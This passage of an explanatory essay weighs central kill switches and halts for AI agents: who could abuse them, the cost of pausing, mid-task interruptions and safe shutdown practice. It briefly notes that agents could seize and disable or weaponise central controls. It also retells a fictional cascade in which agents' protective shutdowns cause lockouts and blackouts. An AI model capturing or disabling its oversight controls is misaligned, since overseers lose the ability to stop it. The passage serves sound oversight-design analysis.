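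Giving one body a switch that controls the whole system would create a new danger. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture central controls and disable them or use them as weapons. Someone could also trigger an automatic halt on purpose. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) raises the question of what would stop a hostile country from spending $10 billion to disrupt the stock market. Disrupting the wholesalers' system would cost much less, since 20 bulk orders would set off their alarm.

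### When people depend on the agents

A 15-minute trading halt leaves investors with their shares, but pausing an agent may interrupt something that cannot wait. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional disaster in 2028 that spreads through protective measures. Cloud companies' agents mistake a rush of customers for an attack and lock them out. Firms switch to their own servers, power companies' agents respond to the extra demand with blackouts, and self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances. The story is not evidence of how likely such a chain is, but each shutdown in it would make sense on its own.

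The harm from a halt depends on what it stops. If 500 pharmacies and clinics each order 20 packs a week, stopping their purchases of this medicine for one day would delay about 1,400 packs. Most could cover the delay from their shelves. If the two model providers stopped their models instead, every other agent on those models would stop too, including any that renewed prescriptions or booked appointments. The wholesalers could avoid most of the harm by blocking only bulk orders and letting urgent buyers reach a person by phone.

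Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. If an agent has taken a hospital's booking system offline to update it, halting the agent would leave the system offline. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for safe ways to resume after an unjustified interruption. Agents that do important work also need a safe way to stop, such as restoring the old version before they shut down. Their deployers should practise these shutdowns with staff, who may otherwise forget how to do the work themselves.
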